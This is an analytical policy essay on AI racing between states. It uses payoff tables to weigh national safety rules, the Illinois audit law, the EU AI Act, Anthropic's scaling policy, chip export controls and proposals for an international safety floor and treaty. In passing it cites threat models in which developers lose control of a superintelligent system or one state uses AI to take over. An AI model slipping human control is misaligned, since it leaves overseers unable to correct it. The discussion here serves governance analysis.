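# AI racing between states: common safety rules or a joint international project

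## Why national safety rules equalise firms but not states

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of this work, and many people in the American government see it as a contest with China. The models that write software and help with research could also help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) adds the danger of malfunction, including people losing control of a system, and notes that experts disagree about how likely such a loss of control is.

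A developer can make a model safer by testing it for longer, screening what users ask of it, guarding it against theft, or holding it back until a fault is fixed. The alignment tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. Time matters most when rivals are close. A developer's lead is the time by which it is ahead of the next developer in capability, and a month spent on safety shortens it by a month. Racing means cutting safety effort or time for fear that a competitor will get ahead.

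The ordinary remedy is a safety floor, a minimum set of safety duties that every covered developer must meet. If all of them pay the same alignment tax, none loses customers by paying it. A government can impose a floor on developers in its territory, but it has much less control over developers under a rival government. That weakness has become an argument against having a floor at all. According to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, President Donald Trump has said that leaving AI rules to individual US states is too risky in the race with China. His administration has also promised to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning that race, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

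### Two developers under one government

A small example with illustrative numbers shows why national safety rules work for firms in one country. Developers A and B each earn 10, and safety costs each of them 2. A developer that skips safety reaches the market sooner and takes 4 from a careful rival. It also causes both developers an expected harm of 2.5 each, where expected harm is the size of a possible disaster multiplied by its probability.

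| | B is careful | B skips safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1.5, B gets 11.5 |
| **A skips safety** | A gets 11.5, B gets 1.5 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

A and B each start with 10. If both are careful, each spends 2 on safety and ends with 8. If neither is careful, each suffers 2.5 of harm from itself and 2.5 from the other, and ends with 5. If only A skips safety, it gains 4 in business from B, suffers the 2.5 of harm it causes itself, and ends with 11.5. B spends 2 on safety, loses 4 in business, suffers 2.5 of harm from A, and ends with 1.5.

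If B is careful, A gets 11.5 by skipping and 8 by being careful. If B skips, A gets 5 by skipping and 1.5 by being careful. Skipping is therefore better for A by 3.5 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and get 5 each, although each would get 8 if both were careful.

A fine of 4 on skipping reverses this. Against a careful rival, skipping now yields 7.5 and care yields 8. Against a rival that skips, skipping yields 1 and care yields 1.5. Both developers therefore choose care, nobody pays the fine, and each ends up 3 better off than before the law. Any fine above 3.5 would have the same effect. So a company can sensibly want a law that binds it, provided the law binds its competitors too.

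### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted a rule of roughly this kind on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and its law goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The text that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and takes in more than $500 million a year. Each such company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, hire an auditor to check that it follows the plan. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and the fee may not depend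 on the findings.

One state's law can bind most of the American industry, because a developer is unlikely to build a separate product for Illinois. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the three state laws a de facto national standard for this reason. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers put the three states' share of the US AI market at about 40 per cent. Much of the technology industry lobbied hard against the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

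But the Illinois law equalises the paperwork of safety more than its cost. Every large developer has the same audit duty, but each writes its own plan. The Senate text lists ten subjects that a plan must cover and sets no level of protection for any of them, so a company with a thin plan can pass the same audit at a lower alignment tax. The penalties are also small. The Senate text capped them at $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's yearly revenue, and $3 million for later ones. Such fines may well be enough to stop developers skipping an audit, but they seem unlikely to stop one from releasing a valuable model that its own plan says to hold back. In the example, the fine had to exceed 3.5 on earnings of 10.

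### The same developers under two governments

If developer B is instead in another country, and each government counts what happens to its own developer and public, the payoffs stay the same. Country A still has its fine, but country B has none, and its developer skips safety. Government A can keep the fine and get 1.5, or repeal it and get 5.

Repealing the rule saves the 2 spent on safety and recovers the 4 in lost business, but adds 2.5 in harm. Country B's developer causes the same harm either way. Even if country B had a rule, repeal would still be the better choice, yielding 11.5 rather than 8. Each government now faces the same incentives its developer faced before the fine.

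These results depend on setting the harm that each skipper does to each country at 2.5. A developer that skips precautions gains 6 (the 2 it saves and the 4 it takes) but also hurts itself and its own country, so the advantage of skipping shrinks as the harm grows. Once the harm exceeds 6, taking care is the better choice whatever the rival does, even without an enforcer. If the harm is below 1, precautions cost the two countries more than they save, and neither should want them. Racing is therefore a problem only when the harm is between 1 and 6.

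So whether there is a gap to close depends on beliefs about the risk. An expected harm of 6 could be a one-in-ten chance of losing 60 or a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 600. A government has reason to set the expected harm higher than a company does, because a company can lose no more than it owns, while a government is responsible for everyone who might be hurt.

The harm that precautions would prevent is easy to confuse with the total danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that they can be very small with the right choices. On that view, skipping precautions does a lot of damage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, see no robust means of controlling systems much more capable than people, and want the capacity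 for a worldwide halt. On their view, the danger is larger, but current precautions may remove little of it. People can therefore expect present safety methods to prevent little harm either because they think AI is harmless or because they think the methods are hopeless.

Governments can also disagree about how large the harm is. Suppose government A puts it at 7 and government B at 2.5. A keeps its safety rule because it expects repeal to leave it worse off. B's developer skips the precautions anyway, and A suffers the harm despite its own restraint.

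### How competition between states differs

The example treats countries as if they were firms, but they differ in ways that change the calculation. One of these differences makes the gap smaller.

States have no common enforcer that could penalise them from outside. Government A cannot repair its own position with a fine, because a fine only moves money from a developer to the treasury of the same country and leaves the national total at 1.5 or 5. Illinois, by contrast, is subject to Congress. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI framework by November 2026, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, but it could, and the Senate text of the Illinois law already lets developers comply by meeting an equivalent or stricter federal rule. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the leading House bill, proposed on 19 November that weaker state laws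 should give way to it and stricter ones stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Countries must agree to be bound, and then each must check that the others are keeping the agreement, which is called verification. Scholefield and colleagues point out that verification will probably need several countries' help, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

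The gap narrows when the two states' developers do not sell in the same market. The 4 in the example is business that a careless developer takes from a careful one, which it can do only where customers can choose between them. If each developer sold only at home, the 4 would fall to zero. Skipping would then save 2 and cost 2.5, so government A would keep its rule even if B had none. Where the developers do share a market, a government can sometimes apply its law to a foreign developer that sells there, as the European Union does. Those who say that foreign competition makes domestic rules unaffordable therefore need to show how much business would move. Leakage, which occurs when development moves to places a rule does not cover or grows there, differs from one rule to the next and has to be measured.

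Unlike firms, states compete for security as well as income, and a country that falls behind may fear for its safety. In the version with separate markets, if a country loses 1 in security by being behind and gains 1 by being ahead, then keeping the rule against a careless rival yields 4.5 and repealing it yields 5. The country is again tempted to repeal the rule, even though it would lose no customers by keeping it. Any security stake above 0.5 has this effect, and the stake has no upper limit. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma, a situation in which each side's attempt to make itself safer frightens the other into doing the same. They cite writers who believe that the first state to build a system far beyond human ability could take over the world, and they add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side has to guess what the other has.

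That fear is a weaker reason to skip safety than people often assume. A technology powerful enough to give one country dominance could presumably also do enormous damage if its builders lost control of it, and Rendall and colleagues list loss of control as one of three dangers of a race. The expected harm therefore rises with the security stake, and only the security stake is a reason to skip safety. The rival's intentions are also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking a race it could avoid.

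Combining a country's developers into a single national project does not end racing between states either. Barnett and Scher compare lightly regulated companies with an American national project. They argue that the project could impose safeguards centrally, which addresses racing between companies, but they list an arms race among its drawbacks. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both cases. The ratings are their own judgement, not measurements, but the reasoning matches the example: a government can remove its developers' reason to race each other while still having a reason to race a rival state.

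### Anthropic's conditional pause

A company whose competitors face no binding rule is in much the same position as government A. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its reasoning about that position in writing. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This commitment implied a pause if the measures were not ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped it.

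The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still commits the company to delay in two cases. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those able to replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will match them, delaying if necessary. In other cases it promises no delay, although it says it would strongly consider one.

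Most of this follows from the example's numbers. When Anthropic has a large lead, no rival is close enough to take the 4, and being careful lowers Anthropic's payoff by only 2. If its rivals are careful, Anthropic commits to being careful too, which gives each of them 8. The commitment doesn't apply if its rivals are careless, because being careful would then leave Anthropic with 1.5.

Anthropic's stated reason, however, is safety rather than income. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the example, by contrast, a careful developer removes 2.5 of harm whatever its rival does. Anthropic is saying that its own restraint might remove very little harm, or even add some. That may be true, but it is a convenient belief for a company in a race,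 and a government could say the same about its rival.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also blamed tests too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and a political climate hostile to regulation. Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that the change was less sharp than it looked. The first policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second also let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both policies began with strong measures that the company could relax, whereas the 2026 policy begins with weaker measures and strengthens them if others do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they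 came to prefer it to a promise that the company would probably not have kept.

Companies do take some safety measures that no law requires. Anthropic reports that it adopted its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse voluntarily and at reasonable cost. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly. A company will accept some alignment tax while its rivals go ahead, but it is unclear how large a tax it will accept, or for how long.

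Anthropic's policy says countries should try to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. This is one of several possible ways to address the gap left by national rules.

### Four candidate answers

Under national action alone, each government sets minimum safety rules for the developers it can reach and keeps them whatever its rivals do. A multinational floor is a set of minimum safety rules that several states agree on and each enforces on its own developers. Under mutual recognition, one state agrees to accept another's safety tests or approvals in place of its own, so developers do not have to repeat the same checks. A joint project is a single frontier AI programme that several governments own and oversee, and its members stop frontier development outside it.

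## The case that national action is enough

Two groups that otherwise agree on little think governments can manage without new international arrangements. One argues that a country can keep strict safety rules whatever its rivals do, because trade spreads the rules abroad and restraint is in the country's own interest. The other argues that rivals will never accept binding limits, so a country must first get ahead and then use some of that lead for safety work.

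### How European law reaches foreign developers

Few frontier developers have their headquarters in the European Union, but many sell there and so fall under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company built it. The company must document how it made and tested the model, share information with businesses that build products on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

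These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The cap in the Illinois Senate's text does not rise with a company's turnover.

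Losing the European market would usually cost a developer more than a fine. A developer that makes a fifth of its profit in Europe would comply rather than leave if compliance cost less than that profit. Compliance can also protect people outside Europe. A company that tests a model for biological risks to satisfy the Commission has tested the same model it sells in Chicago and Tokyo. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European standards through trade the Brussels effect. The effect is weaker for safeguards that a developer can switch off by region, such as a filter on the model's answers.

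Europe cannot use market access to influence a developer that does not want to sell there. A Chinese company can train a model only for customers at home, and an American company can keep its best model for its own research. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. It also exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission can press an American company about a chatbot but cannot inspect an American or Chinese military system. Much of what governments fear from a rival falls under these exemptions.

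The EU's example is also weak evidence of what the United States could do without losing its lead in AI, because the EU has few frontier developers and so has little lead to lose.

### Whether restraint pays on its own

A country might do better with strict safety rules even if no other country adopted them. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that dropping such rules to win the AI race makes sense only if deregulation noticeably speeds up development, the resulting lead lasts, and being ahead adds more security than hasty development takes away.

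Abiri argues that leads do not last, citing Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers. The best American model's advantage there over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. China achieved this with roughly a tenth of America's AI computing capacity. But the figures are old by the standards of AI, and nobody can convert them directly into a lead in months. A gap on an exam also shrinks as both sides approach full marks, even if one is still well ahead on harder work.

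His evidence that rules cause little delay comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, and authorised those firms 40 per cent faster than usual. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. These cases show that regulators can speed up, but a 9.9-month review would still be a very long delay in AI.

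China is a closer comparison. It has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and Abiri reports that a security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. Chinese developers therefore do face rules, contrary to a common claim, although these rules also police political content and don't closely match a Western minimum safety standard.

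Abiri concedes that giving up safety might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. His case therefore depends on the claim that racing makes a country less secure. He argues that it does because AI spreads so fast that adversaries soon get hold of whatever a careless developer builds. That is a good reason not to build AI carelessly, but if AI spreads that fast, a careful country will also soon face whatever a careless rival has built.

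Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider the harder case, in which the winner might dominate everyone else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. Supporters of a race to build it assume that it is feasible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate the others, that a country's security depends on who controls it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept these assumptions, then change the payoffs as their argument proceeds. Each number below is one country's payoff.

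| Step in the argument | Neither races | It races alone | It alone holds back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing brings more risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings gains of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The payoff when both states race falls from 2 to 1 because haste makes several disasters more likely, including loss of control and a war to stop the leader. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because dominance may require a very large lead, and a rival could steal the model or sabotage the project before the lead grew that large. In the last row, cooperation raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5.

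In every row, racing is the better reply to a rival that races, since holding back alone yields 0. In the third row, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. So the dangers of racing and the doubts about its prize can make restraint the better choice only when combined with gains from cooperation. If the chance that the rival holds back is p, restraint in the last row is worth 5p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one-third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, but the order of the payoffs alone shows how much their argument depends on cooperation.

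The case for relying on national action is weakest on how a rival would behave. Its proponents take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They argue that nobody can be certain of this, and that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. As evidence, they note that in 2025 governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries, which would be unlikely in a true race. This shows that a race was avoidable then, but not how a rival would respond to restraint.

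They also mention but set aside the possibility that the catastrophes would be worse than a rival's victory. If so, a country should hold back even when its rival does not, just as care was the better choice in the earlier payoff example once the harm exceeded 6. The case for acting alone would then hold, but only for a government that feared a catastrophe more than losing the race.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that governments have reason to fear the race that much. They assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their survival first. Such a system could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the rival would have a reason to attack before the system was finished. If the rival could steal the work, the lead would disappear.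 The system would also have to improve very fast to leave every other country behind, which would make it harder to control. And the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions.

Yet Katzke and Futerman's own example shows why a frightened government might go ahead anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Suppose also that a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for the United States as losing control of its own. Building then looks like the safer choice. If those are the only dangers, American restraint would be better only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

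Katzke and Futerman think an agreement with verification could change China's behaviour in this way. In their model, two states that both prefer mutual restraint will keep to it if they have enough confidence in each other. They do not claim that an American decision to stop would be enough. Abiri also recommends international cooperation, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. All three papers give good reasons not to race, but they are weak support for the idea that national action is enough.

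A country could instead restrain a rival without its consent by threatening to sabotage its most advanced AI projects. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed that the major powers deter one another this way, first with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but doubt it would be stable, because only the missiles would be left as developers got better at stopping hackers, and there would be fewer large targets to hit as developers learned to do more with less computing power. They leave open whether a country should try it.

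### Staying ahead first

American officials doubt that China would match any American restraint. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He told an audience in Washington on 8 September that if China pulled away on AI "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the assumption that the rival would not return restraint.

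Bessent accepts some safety measures, but his first priority is protecting the US lead. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he told a House committee the administration had spent six months on a framework for speeding up innovation while keeping safeguards. He is also pursuing talks with China about shared risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

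Anthropic also argued for preserving the American lead in testimony to the Senate in December 2025. Its chief executive, Amodei, made the case more fully the following June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in them.

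Amodei also wants regulation while the race is still under way. The same essay calls for compulsory outside testing of powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Government could block a model that failed, and the democracies would coordinate their safety rules and gradually admit other countries, ideally the whole world. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he asked for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. So Amodei values a lead because it allows for safety measures until other countries join in, and he does not claim that it makes agreement unnecessary.

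### What a lead can buy

A country with a 6-month lead can adopt a safety measure that delays it by 3 months and still be 3 months ahead. A measure that delays it by 8 months would leave it 2 months behind.

That calculation covers a single delay. If developers spend 3 months on safety with every new model and the rival doesn't slow down, a 6-month lead is gone after two models. To keep its lead, the country has to gain as much time with each model as it spends on safety. Suppose the rival is short of chips and needs 15 months for work that takes the leader 12. The leader could then spend 3 months on safety with every model and stay 6 months ahead indefinitely.

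A lead does not directly make the rival's system safer, because the rival still finishes its own model with whatever precautions it chose. The lead helps protect against that model only if the leader uses the time to prepare, for example by repairing software before a rival's hacking system can attack it, or finds safety methods that the rival also wants to use.

How much a lead can improve safety depends on its size, and the available estimates measure different things. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about 3 months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of about 7 months since 2023. The estimate for open models is a poor guide to China's position, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed.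 The UK's AI Security Institute compares only cyber skills, and a country could be close behind in hacking but further behind in other fields.

A measure that takes 3 months would leave 4 months of a 7-month lead but use up all of a 3-month lead. A government that cannot tell which estimate of its lead is closer to the truth does not know whether it would still be ahead after a measure that takes 5 months.

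Comparisons of released models can also understate the lead of a company that is holding back a finished model for safety. Releasing a model may itself shorten the lead, because rivals can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. The Straits Times reported that on 8 September 2026 American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American models. Rivals cannot distil a model that they cannot use, so delaying a release by 3 months may shorten the lead by less than 3 months.

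### The chip rule of November 2026

Developers need very large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models. Bessent told the House committee that keeping these chips from other countries was "very important", and Amodei calls American export controls a major contributor to the country's lead. The United States already required a licence to ship such chips to about 40 countries, and to any company with its headquarters or parent in China or another restricted country, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. The law on such rentals was less settled, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

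The US Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November 2026 to close that gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company from a restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can cover chips already installed if the data centre later takes on such a customer. The limit equals the full computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

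With some exceptions, the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The department considers at least the first five more likely than most countries to let chips reach restricted buyers.

Officials will decide applications for large data centres case by case, so this is not a complete ban. Its legal basis is also open to doubt. WilmerHale points out that the department had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill that would have changed the law.

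The department also repealed a January 2025 rule that it had never enforced. The rule included a control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Removing that control seems inconsistent with a policy of protecting the lead, since a rival that gets a copy of the weights can catch up without training the model itself.

If the chip rule works, it slows the rival and gives American developers time they could use for safety work. But the rule places duties on chip suppliers, manufacturers and data centres, and does not require AI developers to use the time that way. Without minimum domestic safety standards, they could use it to get further ahead.

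Critics reply that such controls intensify the race. Abiri says Chinese companies responded to earlier controls by stockpiling chips, renting computing abroad and innovating faster. His best-known example is DeepSeek, which matched a leading OpenAI model after spending about $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors. It used H800 chips, which were under American export restrictions. He adds that DeepSeek's total development cost was probably much higher. The example shows that Chinese developers adapted, but it does not show that the controls failed to slow them. An efficient developer with plenty of chips would presumably have got further. The November rule also restricts renting computing abroad.

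The political objection is harder to answer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country that races has two priorities, to avoid slowing itself and to slow its competitor. They argue that such behaviour can convince the competitor that it must race too. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, has said that China will never let any country dominate AI, according to NDTV Profit. He said China could resist by using its control of rare earths, metals important to electronics. Gao was objecting to American dominance in general and does not speak for the Chinese government, but a government that shared his view would have little reason to slow down.

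It is unclear which effect is larger. If the rule delays each Chinese model by 3 months and changes nothing else, American developers can spend 3 months on safety without losing ground. If it also leads the Chinese government to spend more on AI or shorten its own safety reviews, the United States gains less time and faces a more dangerous Chinese system.

Some safety measures will take longer than any lead that chip controls can protect. A country that is 6 months ahead can spend 8 months on a safety measure without falling behind only if its rival is delayed by at least 2 months. The United States can try to impose that delay through chip controls. If the controls don't delay China enough, China would have to slow down voluntarily, which it is unlikely to do without an agreement.

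## The case for a multinational safety floor

A government that would never slow its developers unilaterally might do so if its rival had to do the same. In the payoff example, the two countries get 8 each if both are careful and 5 each if both are careless, so both would gain if each could trust the other to be careful. A multinational safety floor is meant to provide that assurance. Companies would stay private and keep competing, and each country would keep its own technology.

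*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out such a scheme in detail. It starts from interests that rival governments already share. Someone could use an AI model to design a pathogen in one country and release it in another. Countries with leading AI companies want to sell abroad, and other countries want access to safe AI. Companies would rather meet one set of rules than dozens. Companies also have reason to fear each other's accidents. The nuclear disasters at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima turned people against nuclear power far from the reactors that failed, and one AI disaster could turn people against every AI developer. Governments would not have to agree about privacy or free speech, because the floor would cover only risks they all want to reduce, chiefly threats to public safety.

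### Certifying countries instead of companies

The scheme centres on a new body, the International AI Organization (IAIO), which would write the safety standards with national regulators. It would need help from AI companies, which have most of the technical knowledge. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for the leading nuclear states, while giving other countries a voice. They leave open whether the IAIO should belong to the United Nations, because the great powers disagree more about AI than about aviation or nuclear power.

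As an example of a standard, they propose that each country issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than about 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one in Illinois. The developer would have to describe the training method, data and hardware to its national regulator before training began. Companies that train large models would need a separate licence. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind, and could lose it for renting chips to an unlicensed developer.

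The IAIO would then certify countries, not companies. It would check that a country had put the standards into law and could enforce them, and the country's own regulator would oversee the developers. The main reason for this division is secrecy. An inspector may need to see how a company trained a model to judge whether it is safe, and an international staff with that knowledge would be an obvious target for spies. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. A national regulator can also act faster than an international one. Countries without the expertise could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, but their own governments would still impose the penalties.

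Secrecy also makes the IAIO's job harder. It would have to judge the American regulator without seeing most of what that regulator sees, and a government that wanted its developers to win could pass strict laws and then approve everything. Writing the standards also requires secret information. If a company discovers how to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, a threshold of 10^24 operations becomes ten times too high, but its government may not want rivals to know about the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a new standard without explaining it, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources. They concede that other states would find an unexplained recommendation less persuasive.

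Under the scheme Trager, Kreps and Harack describe in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a country would fail certification if its rules were too lax or if it did not enforce them. Certified countries would then refuse imports whose supply chains contained AI from that country. They could also stop selling it advanced chips and other materials for building AI. Certification would not entitle a country to chips, however, so the United States could keep its export controls on China even if China passed. That would make the scheme easier for the United States to accept, but it would remove what may be China's best reason to join.

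### How the import rule changes the payoffs

When the customers are in certified countries, the import rule stops a careless developer from taking 4 in business from a careful one. A careless country facing a careful rival then gets 7.5, which is its original 10 minus the 2.5 of harm it does to itself, but it would get 8 by being careful. A careful country facing a careless rival gets 5.5, up from 1.5, and would get only 5 if it dropped its precautions. Being careful is now the better choice whatever the other country does. The careless country may also lose exports it already had, which strengthens the incentive to be careful.

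The rule works only if members apply it. When a country breaks an international agreement, the others often leave the punishment to someone else, because punishing a trading partner is expensive. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the import and export bans a condition of certification. Each member would have to write the bans into its own law, and a member that later dropped them would lose its certificate and its access to the other members' markets. Punishment would then be automatic unless governments acted to prevent it.

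Such an agreement would be harder to start, since governments would have to accept the bans in advance. It would also depend heavily on the largest markets. If one of them left, the remaining members would have to choose between the agreement and trade with that market, and Trager and colleagues warn that other members could then leave too. Still, they have some evidence for using trade as the penalty. A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that treaties on trade and finance did better. Trade restrictions also backed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

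### What the scheme borrows from other industries

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises aviation and publishes the results. It leaves punishment to national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country's supervision falls short, and China and the EU have related policies. Countries whose airlines want to fly to these markets therefore have a reason to meet the standard. ICAO also helps countries that fail. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

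In shipping, the International Maritime Organization similarly audits states but cannot punish them. Other countries, however, can detain ships from a state with poor standards or refuse them entry to their ports. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, is a model for judging results as well as laws. It assesses each country against 11 outcomes and publishes lists of those with weak controls.

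Trager and colleagues offer two figures as evidence that these arrangements work. The world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. The aviation figure is weak evidence of ICAO's effect, because aircraft, engines and weather forecasting also improved greatly. The FATF figure shows that the threat of a bad listing can change national laws, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen as a result.

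Common safety rules are easier to set for aviation than for AI. No country gains an advantage over its rivals from unsafe airliners, so the great powers wanted much the same rules, whereas a country that cuts AI precautions may gain time over its rivals. Investigators can also usually find out why a plane crashed, and aviation regulators have decades of accidents to learn from. AI regulators would have to set many of their standards before the disasters they were trying to prevent.

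### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The IAIO could punish a country for poor regulation, but it could not stop a dangerous model. The power to stop one is central to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025. The treaty would apply to models above a threshold of training computation. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models in the UK, the United States and several other countries, would set and revise this threshold.

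Scholefield and colleagues do not give a number for the threshold. The other proposals they review range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousand-fold difference. They regard any such threshold as a first filter, because computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less of it. One paper they cite recommends revising the number as often as every couple of months. States usually amend treaties much more slowly, which is a good reason to leave the number to the institutes.

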